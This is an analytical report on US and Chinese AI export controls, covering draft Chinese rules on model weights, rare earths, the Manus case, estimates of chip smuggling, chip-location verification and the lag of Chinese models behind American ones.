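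A separate entry would restrict models that companies train on "important data" and offer as services. China's internet regulator defines important data broadly, as data whose leak could endanger security, the economy or public safety. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains that the restriction could apply even if the data never left China. The draft exempts models if the important data is lawfully public, or if it makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data and the developer meets further safety conditions.

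### Could a Chinese company still publish its weights?

Under the draft, a new release above the thresholds could go ahead, but it would count as an export and need at least an automatic licence. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The table shows how the draft and the ministry's explanation of it would treat a restricted model.

| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment if the draft becomes law |
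|---|---|
| Lets foreign customers use the model through an API, app or website | Not controlled |
| Puts a lightweight version on phones or computers abroad | Not controlled |
| Runs the model in its own data centre abroad | Export, with automatic licensing possible |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer | Export, licence needed |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Export, with automatic licensing possible |

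MOFCOM says automatic licensing would let companies export almost as soon as they file. But the government would learn of each release in advance, and it could later withdraw the easier procedure. The columnist Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing it could cut off open models, but is not doing so now. The exemption for published technology gives developers a reason to release large models before the rule is final.

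A Chinese company that runs its model on rented chips in Malaysia might not qualify for automatic licensing, because the ministry's example is of a company using its own cloud. The company would need China's permission to move the weights, and the Malaysian operator might also need a US licence to provide the chips under the November rule on data centres.

Some developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking abilities. The timing suggests that the draft influenced them. But Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons to keep its weights private, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has said that models are becoming capable of real harm.

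The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the additions as proposals. However, the registration duty has applied since 16 October. It covers sales and licences of the listed technologies to foreigners, and foreign takeovers of the technologies' owners.

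### Rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and other components, including parts of chipmaking machines. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025, after President Trump announced worldwide tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of them, and it still does.

In October 2025 China added five more elements to its export controls and claimed authority over some goods made abroad. Under MOFCOM's Announcement 61, a listed foreign-made product would have needed a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese materials made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value, compared with the usual American threshold of 25 per cent.

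Under Announcement 61, Chinese officials would also decide case by case whether to allow exports of rare earths for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the equipment to make and test either. They would review exports for research on AI with potential military uses in the same way, and would generally reject applications to supply foreign armed forces. A Dutch toolmaker or a Taiwanese foundry could therefore have needed China's approval for materials in its supply chain, much as Chinese companies need US approval for chips.

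The 0.1 per cent rule has not taken effect. It was due to start on 1 December 2025, but China suspended the October measures in November 2025, after Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 MOFCOM extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The wider US-China trade truce expires the same day.

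China has similarly suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which it imposed in December 2024 after new American chip restrictions. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) gives 27 January 2027 as the suspension's new end date. Exporters still need licences for these minerals, and sales to the US military remain illegal.

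### The Manus case

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research and coding with little supervision. Its parent company was founded in China in 2022 and later moved its headquarters to Singapore, but it kept engineers in Beijing and Wuhan. Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion in December 2025. Sources told Reuters that neither company had asked China to approve the sale or the move.

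Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January 2026, and in March they barred two of the founders from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, ordered the companies to cancel the deal. The Standard's *Blocking of Meta's AI startup buy raises risk* attributes the order to China's security review of foreign investment. The state-backed Global Times argued that the issue was how far Manus depended on Chinese technology, talent and data, wherever its headquarters were.

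Thubron reports in *China blocks Meta's $2 billion Manus deal over national security concerns* that officials had also examined whether the sale broke export control rules. The October draft adds entries for AI agents, which suggests that the older catalogue did not clearly cover what Manus had built.

The order had more effect than someone briefed on it had suggested to the Financial Times. Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus by June, and in August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again. The person had said that a completed deal is hard to undo and that the order was mainly a warning and a source of leverage before a summit with Trump.

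ChinaTalk says the October announcement "effectively codifies" the Manus case, because it covers changes in who controls a technology. But for now, a company in Manus's position would only have to register such a sale. It would need a licence only after the catalogue changes, and only if its technology met the thresholds for agents.

The government has also tried to control foreign investment in AI companies before any sale is proposed. In April it was reportedly telling companies, including ByteDance and Moonshot, not to accept American investment without approval.

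### Pressure not to buy American chips

China restricts purchases of foreign AI chips, mostly through instructions to companies. It discouraged purchases of the H20 and has approved H200 purchases one at a time. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China. In November 2025, Reuters reported that the ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres also applied to unfinished projects, and that those less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips.

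These measures guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, and they reduce China's dependence on a supplier whose government can withdraw permission to export. Officials mostly give the instructions privately, so they can relax them for one company or one month without changing any law. This also makes it difficult for suppliers or foreign governments to know what the policy is.

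In August 2026, China tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States and sanctioned seven American companies in response to US restrictions on imports of Chinese technology. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), a note from a Japanese centre on trade controls, lists American bans on foreign drones, routers and advanced robots.

### Chinese and American powers compared

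| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Licences based on performance | No confirmed export entry; officials discourage purchases of American chips |
| Model weights | No entry since November 2026 | Entry proposed; registration required since October |
| Use of a model over the internet | Restricted for two Anthropic models in June 2026 | Excluded from the draft |
| Foreign-made goods | Foreign direct product rule and content thresholds | 0.1 per cent rule for rare earths, suspended |
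| Named foreign organisations | Entity List | Control list and watch list |
| Transfers to foreigners at home | Deemed exports | The 2020 law covers supplying controlled items to foreign persons |
| Unpublished orders | Is-informed letters | Private instructions to companies |

China has copied much of the American export control system, including jurisdiction over goods made abroad. The main difference is what each country can withhold. The United States and its allies dominate chips and chipmaking equipment, while China dominates rare earths and has popular AI models that foreign developers can download.

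Beijing gives safety as the main reason for the AI entries. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a ministry spokesperson warned that criminals or hostile groups could use the technologies against infrastructure, defence systems and government networks. The ministry says the revision follows international practice and targets no particular country. Safety is a good explanation for the ban on malicious-code tools, but a weaker one for the limits on chip design and the solar-panel technologies in the same announcement.

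Critics see the catalogue as a source of leverage. ChinaTalk describes it as a list of technologies for which the rest of the world depends on China. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told The Straits Times that the draft was "more than routine maintenance" because it covers industries where China has a growing advantage. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to Beijing, largely agrees and welcomes the controls as a counterweight to American restrictions on hardware.

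Article 48 of China's Export Control Law explicitly allows reciprocal measures against a country that abuses export controls to endanger China's security or interests. The suspended mineral and rare-earth rules are consistent with retaliation, since China introduced them during disputes with the United States and paused them as part of a trade deal.

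## How many controlled chips reach China anyway?

Smugglers probably moved several hundred thousand controlled AI chips into China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these chips had the computing power of 660,000 H100s, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Two cases that no court has decided account for most of the smuggling that prosecutors and journalists have alleged. BIS, which enforces the controls, had a total budget of $191 million in 2025. As of 4 December 2026, Congress was close to passing a bill that would require some way of checking where exported chips are.

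### The 2024 estimate

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Later estimates build on this paper.

CNAS started from news reports of individual deals, including one order of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million and another order worth $103 million. It then modelled two general routes. In one, shell companies outside China buy small batches of chips from resellers and send them on to China. In the other, a working cloud company places large orders and passes on some of the chips. CNAS did not know how many such companies exist or how many chips each one moves, so it ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each unknown and records the spread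 of the totals.

As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The quantities on offer implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. Two dealers may advertise the same chips, and dealers may advertise chips they don't yet have.

### Estimates through 2025

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, published its estimate in April 2026. Epoch counts chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so a B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

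Epoch made two separate estimates of the same quantity and blended them. The first follows chips as they leave legitimate suppliers. Epoch added up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered the total for claims that may be false and for chips that may never have arrived, then raised it for smuggling that nobody had noticed. For the second adjustment it assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion comes to light, with a median of 25 per cent. That assumption matters more than any other:

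282,000 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 353,000

282,000 ÷ 0.10 = 2,820,000

These figures are before any discount for false allegations. Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling is detected, so Epoch drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent).

The second estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise. Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each sells in a year, between 204 and 12,000. The two lowest figures give fewer than 8,000 chips and the two highest give 1.8 million, although both extremes are unlikely under the model. Epoch then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer.

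The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents from the supplier side and 700,000 from the dealer side. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* projected the CNAS estimate forward and got a lower figure.

| Estimate | Period | Inferred from | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | News reports and a simulation | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
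| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | CNAS's figure, extended | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | Indictments, news reports, dealer numbers | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than the table suggests. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work, and Epoch took its dealer numbers for 2024 and most of its sales volumes from CNAS, so an error in those inputs would affect all three.

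Customs records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the gap, because exporters have a strong reason to hide controlled chips from Malaysian customs, while importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. If the $3.2 billion difference were all AI servers, at the prices and mix of chips that Epoch assumes for its largest smuggling case, it would equal about 180,000 H100s. But some of it may have an innocent explanation, since customs agencies often disagree about goods that travel through a third port, and the same trade category includes ordinary servers.

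At the other extreme, C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips named in documents. It found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought in about six months. C4ADS says its count almost certainly understates the true volume, since few smugglers declare the chip model. The documents do confirm that the buyers include institutions with ties to China's defence industry.

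### Smuggled chips as a share of China's computing power

Epoch says that the alleged total, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, equals about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. The legal and domestic supply was therefore about

300,000 ÷ 0.25 = 1.2 million

and the smuggled share, using Epoch's central estimate, was

660,000 ÷ (1,200,000 + 660,000) ≈ 35%

Epoch estimates that smuggled chips provide between 19 and 57 per cent of China's AI computing power. Smuggling would be China's largest source of computing power at the high end of that range, and a supplement to what it can get by other means at the low end.

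A second set of Epoch figures gives a similar result. Epoch equates 660,000 H100s with about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which puts the world total at the equivalent of about 22 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of that total at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Five per cent of 22 million is 1.1 million, close to the 1.2 million above. Epoch's figures are therefore consistent with each other, but they could share an error.

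CNAS's estimate of the smuggled share for 2024 was much lower, with a median of 10 per cent of the computing power China acquired that year for training and 6 per cent of what it acquired for running finished models. Smuggling probably grew in 2025, when the United States banned the H20 for three months and Blackwell chips reached the black market. These shares all exclude chips that Chinese companies lawfully rented abroad.

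### Prosecutions in the United States

The largest case concerns employees of Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. Prosecutors accuse them of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed them to brokers who shipped them to China. According to Epoch, the only explicit figure in the indictment for servers that reached China is $510 million, in April and May 2025. The indictment also alleges that most of the servers the front company ordered went to China, because the company had nowhere to store or use so many. Epoch therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers reached China.

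| US case | Quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | About 80,000 chips, by Epoch's estimate | Indicted; outcome unconfirmed |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 H100-equivalents | Outcome unconfirmed |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s | Outcome unconfirmed |

The Supermicro case and Megaspeed make up 89 per cent of Epoch's alleged total of 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has charged Megaspeed, and if the allegation against it is false, the total would fall to about 171,000. The three smaller cases together come to about 3,500, or 1 per cent. Hao Global's 1,776 chips, the only quantity Epoch takes from a plea deal, make up 0.6 per cent.

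In November 2026, the Justice and Commerce departments said prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged a total of 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

### The missing chips at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, became one of Nvidia's largest customers in South-east Asia within two years. Bloomberg reported that by November 2025 it had imported $4.6 billion of hardware, including at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling mainly because of the difference of about 50,000 chips.

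Missing chips may not have been smuggled. They could be in storage, on their way to a site, or with a lawful buyer, and Epoch's model allows for none of them having gone to China. Nvidia said in December 2025 that an internal review had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. C4ADS is less sure and describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba, through subsidiaries, lent Megaspeed money in 2024 and is its largest customer. That relationship could simply reflect lawful renting.

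To support its denials, Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A full count of serial numbers would settle most of the dispute.

The American investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed that month and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

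BIS did not add Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. By then the case had become a political scandal. *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, says Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned two weeks earlier over an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, an accusation Beijing calls groundless. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang on the day of the listing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained about the delay and asked whether Nvidia had made a real effort to know its client.

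The listing does not establish that the companies diverted any chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the rule as citing a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diversion.

The listing's practical effect is also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that it will hardly affect Megaspeed's purchases, because BIS left out a designation that extends such listings to more foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, the separate product rule for advanced chips already covers them wherever they come from. On that reading, which fits the text of the November rule better, the listing makes a licence harder to get. Megaspeed already needed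 one under the new five-country requirement, but BIS would have judged its applications case by case and will now refuse them by default. The missing designation matters mainly for weaker chips.

### What BIS has to work with

BIS's budget is far smaller than the trade it polices. CNAS puts BIS's total budget for 2025 at $191 million, of which about $55 million went to export enforcement. The servers in the Supermicro case alone were worth 13 times the total budget. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three deals that journalists uncovered in 2024. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for 2026, an increase of 64 per cent. It is unconfirmed whether Congress granted the request, how many export control officers BIS now has abroad, and how many end-use checks they carry out on chips.

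An end-use check is a visit to see whether goods are where the buyer said they would be. It shows only which chips are in the building that day, so an officer who finds 1,000 needs sales records to know whether there should be 2,000. CNAS therefore recommends that sellers notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership of controlled chips, which BIS could require under its existing powers. CNAS also wants Congress to reward whistleblowers and let private citizens sue violators for a share of the penalty.

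Civil fines for export control violations can reach twice the value of the transaction, so a seller could be fined more than $200 million for a single $103 million order. The Commerce Department says its monetary penalties have risen 18-fold compared with the Biden administration, but that figure covers all export control cases, not only chip smuggling. Fines do little to deter a shell company with no assets, which gives BIS a reason to pursue manufacturers and distributors instead.

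Before it listed Megaspeed, the Commerce Department had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the government had held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, among others. Adding a name takes an interagency decision and a short notice in the Federal Register, so a 13-month pause looks more like policy than a lack of money or staff.

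### How Malaysia and Singapore have responded

Both governments have acted against diversion, partly under American pressure. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, as Fortune (2025) reported. He formed a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules, and Malaysia introduced the permit requirement for American AI chips that July.

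Singapore has relied on criminal law. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained controlled Nvidia chips, in transactions worth $390 million. Two entries in Epoch's list of cases, worth $140 million and $250 million, total the same amount and appear to describe this case. If so, it involved about 15,600 chips, more than four times as many as the three smaller American cases combined. By July 2026 prosecutors had filed further fraud and money-laundering charges against four people and charged four companies (Hsiao, 2026, *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*).

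Singapore can use fraud law to punish people who lie to a supplier about where servers are going, without having to enforce another country's export controls. But if the supplier knew the truth and sold anyway, it wasn't deceived, so prosecutors would need a different charge.

Singapore's police have also been investigating Megaspeed since December 2025 for possible breaches of local law. The day after the American listing, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the investigation would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports wider inquiries in both countries and charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held eight chips, as is common, the total would be about 7,300.

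### What a location check can show

Location verification is a way to find out where a chip is without sending an inspector. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares several methods and favours one that measures delay. A "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be:

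maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

In optical fibre a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. It could be in southern Malaysia but not in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

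The method is better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at proving that it was smuggled. Congestion can delay a reply, but nothing can make it arrive sooner than the distance allows, so a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, provided its key is secure. A slow reply may mean that the chip is in China or that it has a bad connection in Johor. A disconnected chip doesn't reply. Millions of chips are already in use, and some may not support a secure check.

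CSET concludes that the system would be affordable, though not cheap, and would give BIS leads for physical inspections. It also warns of "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. To reduce cheating, it recommends that one body track where each chip should be, even after it changes owners several times, and that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

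Nvidia is building its own version, a tool called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use the tool, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on the customer's servers sends data about the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On Blackwell and newer chips, the tool can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. The older Hopper chips, which Epoch estimates made up about 83 per cent of the chips smuggled in 2024, lack this feature.

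The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply. Nvidia also profits from the sales it would be checking, a conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid. Even an accurate location check cannot identify who is renting a chip.

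### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of checking. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsor the May 2025 House bill. Under the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that leave the United States or move within or between foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

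Under the bill, the department could choose location signals, but it could also accept company statements or periodic audits at the customer's site, so a chip would not necessarily need a built-in tracker. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a periodic audit need not be a surprise, so a smuggler could prepare for it. The criticism is fair and applies even more to company statements. Megaspeed's case suggests that a stock count can still be useful. The count revealed the gap of 50,000 chips, but it could not show where they had gone.

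The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him the opposite. He recalls their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but Nvidia's 30 November announcement makes it hard to argue that the requirements are infeasible.

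The commercial objection is more serious. A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that new controls would push customers towards Chinese suppliers. He compares them with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under arms export rules and led foreign manufacturers to advertise satellites without American parts. But location checks would burden honest buyers much less than the licence requirements they already face, and customers who want the fastest chips have few alternatives for now, though they may well dislike a chip that reports its position to a foreign government.

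The bill was not yet law on 4 December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed the day before to include it in the annual defence bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts. The sponsors then had all the approvals they needed from congressional leaders. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, which they have done every year for half a century.

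## Have the controls slowed AI development in China?

The controls have probably left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have and held back its chip production, but they have not kept Chinese models far behind American ones. Since 2022 about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China, compared with 72 per cent in the United States. Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, trailed the best closed models by only about four months in the first half of the year, and by four to seven months on hacking tasks. These measurements can't isolate the effect of the controls, because nobody can observe how China would have developed without them.

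### Computing power in China

Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where AI chips have gone since 2022, and its 10 per cent for China includes chips that China makes itself. Epoch's figure of just over 5 per cent for the end of 2025 counts what Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled chips. Adding its central estimate of smuggling brings the two figures closer:

(1.2 million + 0.66 million) ÷ 22 million H100s ≈ 8%

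Google alone owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, more than four times what all Chinese companies combined have acquired legally. Individual Chinese sites are also smaller. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

China's share has fallen over time. The controls are one likely cause, but American companies have spent so heavily on data centres that China's share might have fallen anyway.

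Licence applications give a better idea of how much Chinese companies would have bought. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed that sellers had applied to send 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved 879,868 of them. If most of the chips were H200s or similar, the applications covered nearly three times the computing power that China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025.

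The applications probably overstate demand. A buyer that expects BIS to approve only part of its order has a reason to request more chips than it needs. ByteDance and Tencent also each appear in applications from both Nvidia and AMD. China's government has let in few of the approved chips, so American licensing was not the only limit on sales in 2026.

McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, a response to the January 2026 rule on H200 sales written for the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated what the sales could add. A million H200s would increase the computing power China installed in 2026 by 250 per cent, compared with relying only on Chinese chips. That implies domestic supply equal to

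1,000,000 ÷ 2.5 = 400,000 H200s

The percentage applies to a single year's additions. A million H200s would add about 83 per cent to China's existing stock, which was equivalent to 1.2 million H100s, not counting smuggled chips.

Other estimates are similar. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that 890,000 chips would bring an increase of more than 250 per cent. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, says a million chips would be about four times what China could make that year. All three sources warn that the sales would erode the American lead, so they are not neutral. Most of the sales they describe have not happened.

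### What limits Huawei's output

Huawei's most powerful AI chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

Estimates of Huawei's total output are also low. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei would produce 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. That is 0.9 to 2.3 per cent of the American total. This share is probably lower than the other estimates because the American total includes companies besides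 Nvidia.

Huawei's share can shrink even while its output grows, because Nvidia is growing faster.

Epoch considers high-bandwidth memory the main bottleneck. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could be around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028. American controls directly cover this memory, and Chinese manufacturers have yet to replace it. *Escape Velocity*, a report by the consultancy Futurum, describes the Chinese memory maker CXMT as one generation behind and forecasts that Chinese companies will produce advanced memory independently by 2028.

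Equipment is another limit. Without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the Chinese foundry SMIC has to print the finest layers of a chip in several passes with older machines. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce defects. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says the equipment controls make it more expensive for China to produce chips on the scale that leading models need. Chinese companies still lawfully bought $38 billion worth of equipment from the five largest suppliers in 2024, according to Asia Financial's *China Bought $40bn Advanced Chip Tools Despite Curbs*.

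Without the controls, Huawei could order processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, as Nvidia does. It would still have a software problem. Epoch describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as poorly documented and prone to bugs. The evidence that the controls have limited how many chips China can make is therefore stronger than the evidence that they have limited how widely developers use them.

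### Have the controls made China more self-sufficient?

The main argument against the controls is that they help Huawei by removing its best competitor. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump's green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025) reports that the Trump administration defended the H200 sales on these grounds. David Sacks, then its lead AI adviser, had said that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost".

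Huawei's sales support this argument. According to Futurum, its quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. Epoch reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power because American restrictions on the H20 chip interrupted Nvidia's sales.

Some of those chips relied on foreign suppliers. Futurum lists both SMIC and TSMC as manufacturers of the main processor in Huawei's Ascend 910C. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on China, wrote that Huawei's recent gains came from a chip it had illegally obtained from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. He expected its next chip to be worse, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. Moolenaar was arguing for strict controls,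 but TSMC's decision to cut off a customer in 2024 supports part of his account.

China wanted its own chip industry before the United States restricted AI chips. Its "Made in China 2025" plan, from 2015, aimed to replace imported semiconductors. A Brookings Institution researcher told a House committee that China is pursuing AI at every level, from chips to applications (Chan 2026). Stewart Baker, a former US security official, called it "a delusion" to think that selling H200 chips to China could keep it dependent.

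When the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China again in 2025 and H200 chips in 2026, the Chinese government discouraged or delayed the purchases and kept foreign chips out of state-funded data centres. The Institute for Progress expects such policies to maintain demand for Chinese chips whatever the United States does. It also says Huawei can't meet Chinese demand even at peak production, so American chips would increase China's computing power without displacing Huawei's chips.

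Supporters of sales can reply that Beijing behaved this way because it had learned from three years of changing American rules not to rely on American suppliers. If the United States had never restricted chips, Chinese companies might have kept buying Nvidia's and bought few from Huawei. Nobody can test that now, but even if it is true, reopening sales would not necessarily undo the effect, because Beijing has seen how quickly Washington can stop them.

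The controls have probably given Huawei more customers while limiting how many chips it can make for them. So far the limit on production has had the larger effect. Epoch estimates that China is still 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply. That could change if Chinese companies learn to make advanced memory chips and lithography machines sooner than they would have without the controls.

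### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch's general estimate of four months is for the gap between open-weight and closed models. It is also a rough measure of the gap between Chinese and American models, because leading open-weight models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, are Chinese.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

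The phrase "not significantly better" favors open models because it lets them count as having caught up with closed models that score slightly higher. If an open model has to score strictly higher than an earlier closed model to count as having caught up, the lag grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025).

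The true lag may be longer. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus on public benchmark scores. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, finds that the lag is almost twice what public benchmarks suggest. American laboratories also hold back some of their best models.

Other rankings show almost no gap. DIGITIMES reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found American and Chinese models alternating in the top position, with differences close to the margin of error. Two models can score nearly the same when most of the tasks are easy for both, so tests of difficult skills are more useful for measuring the gap.

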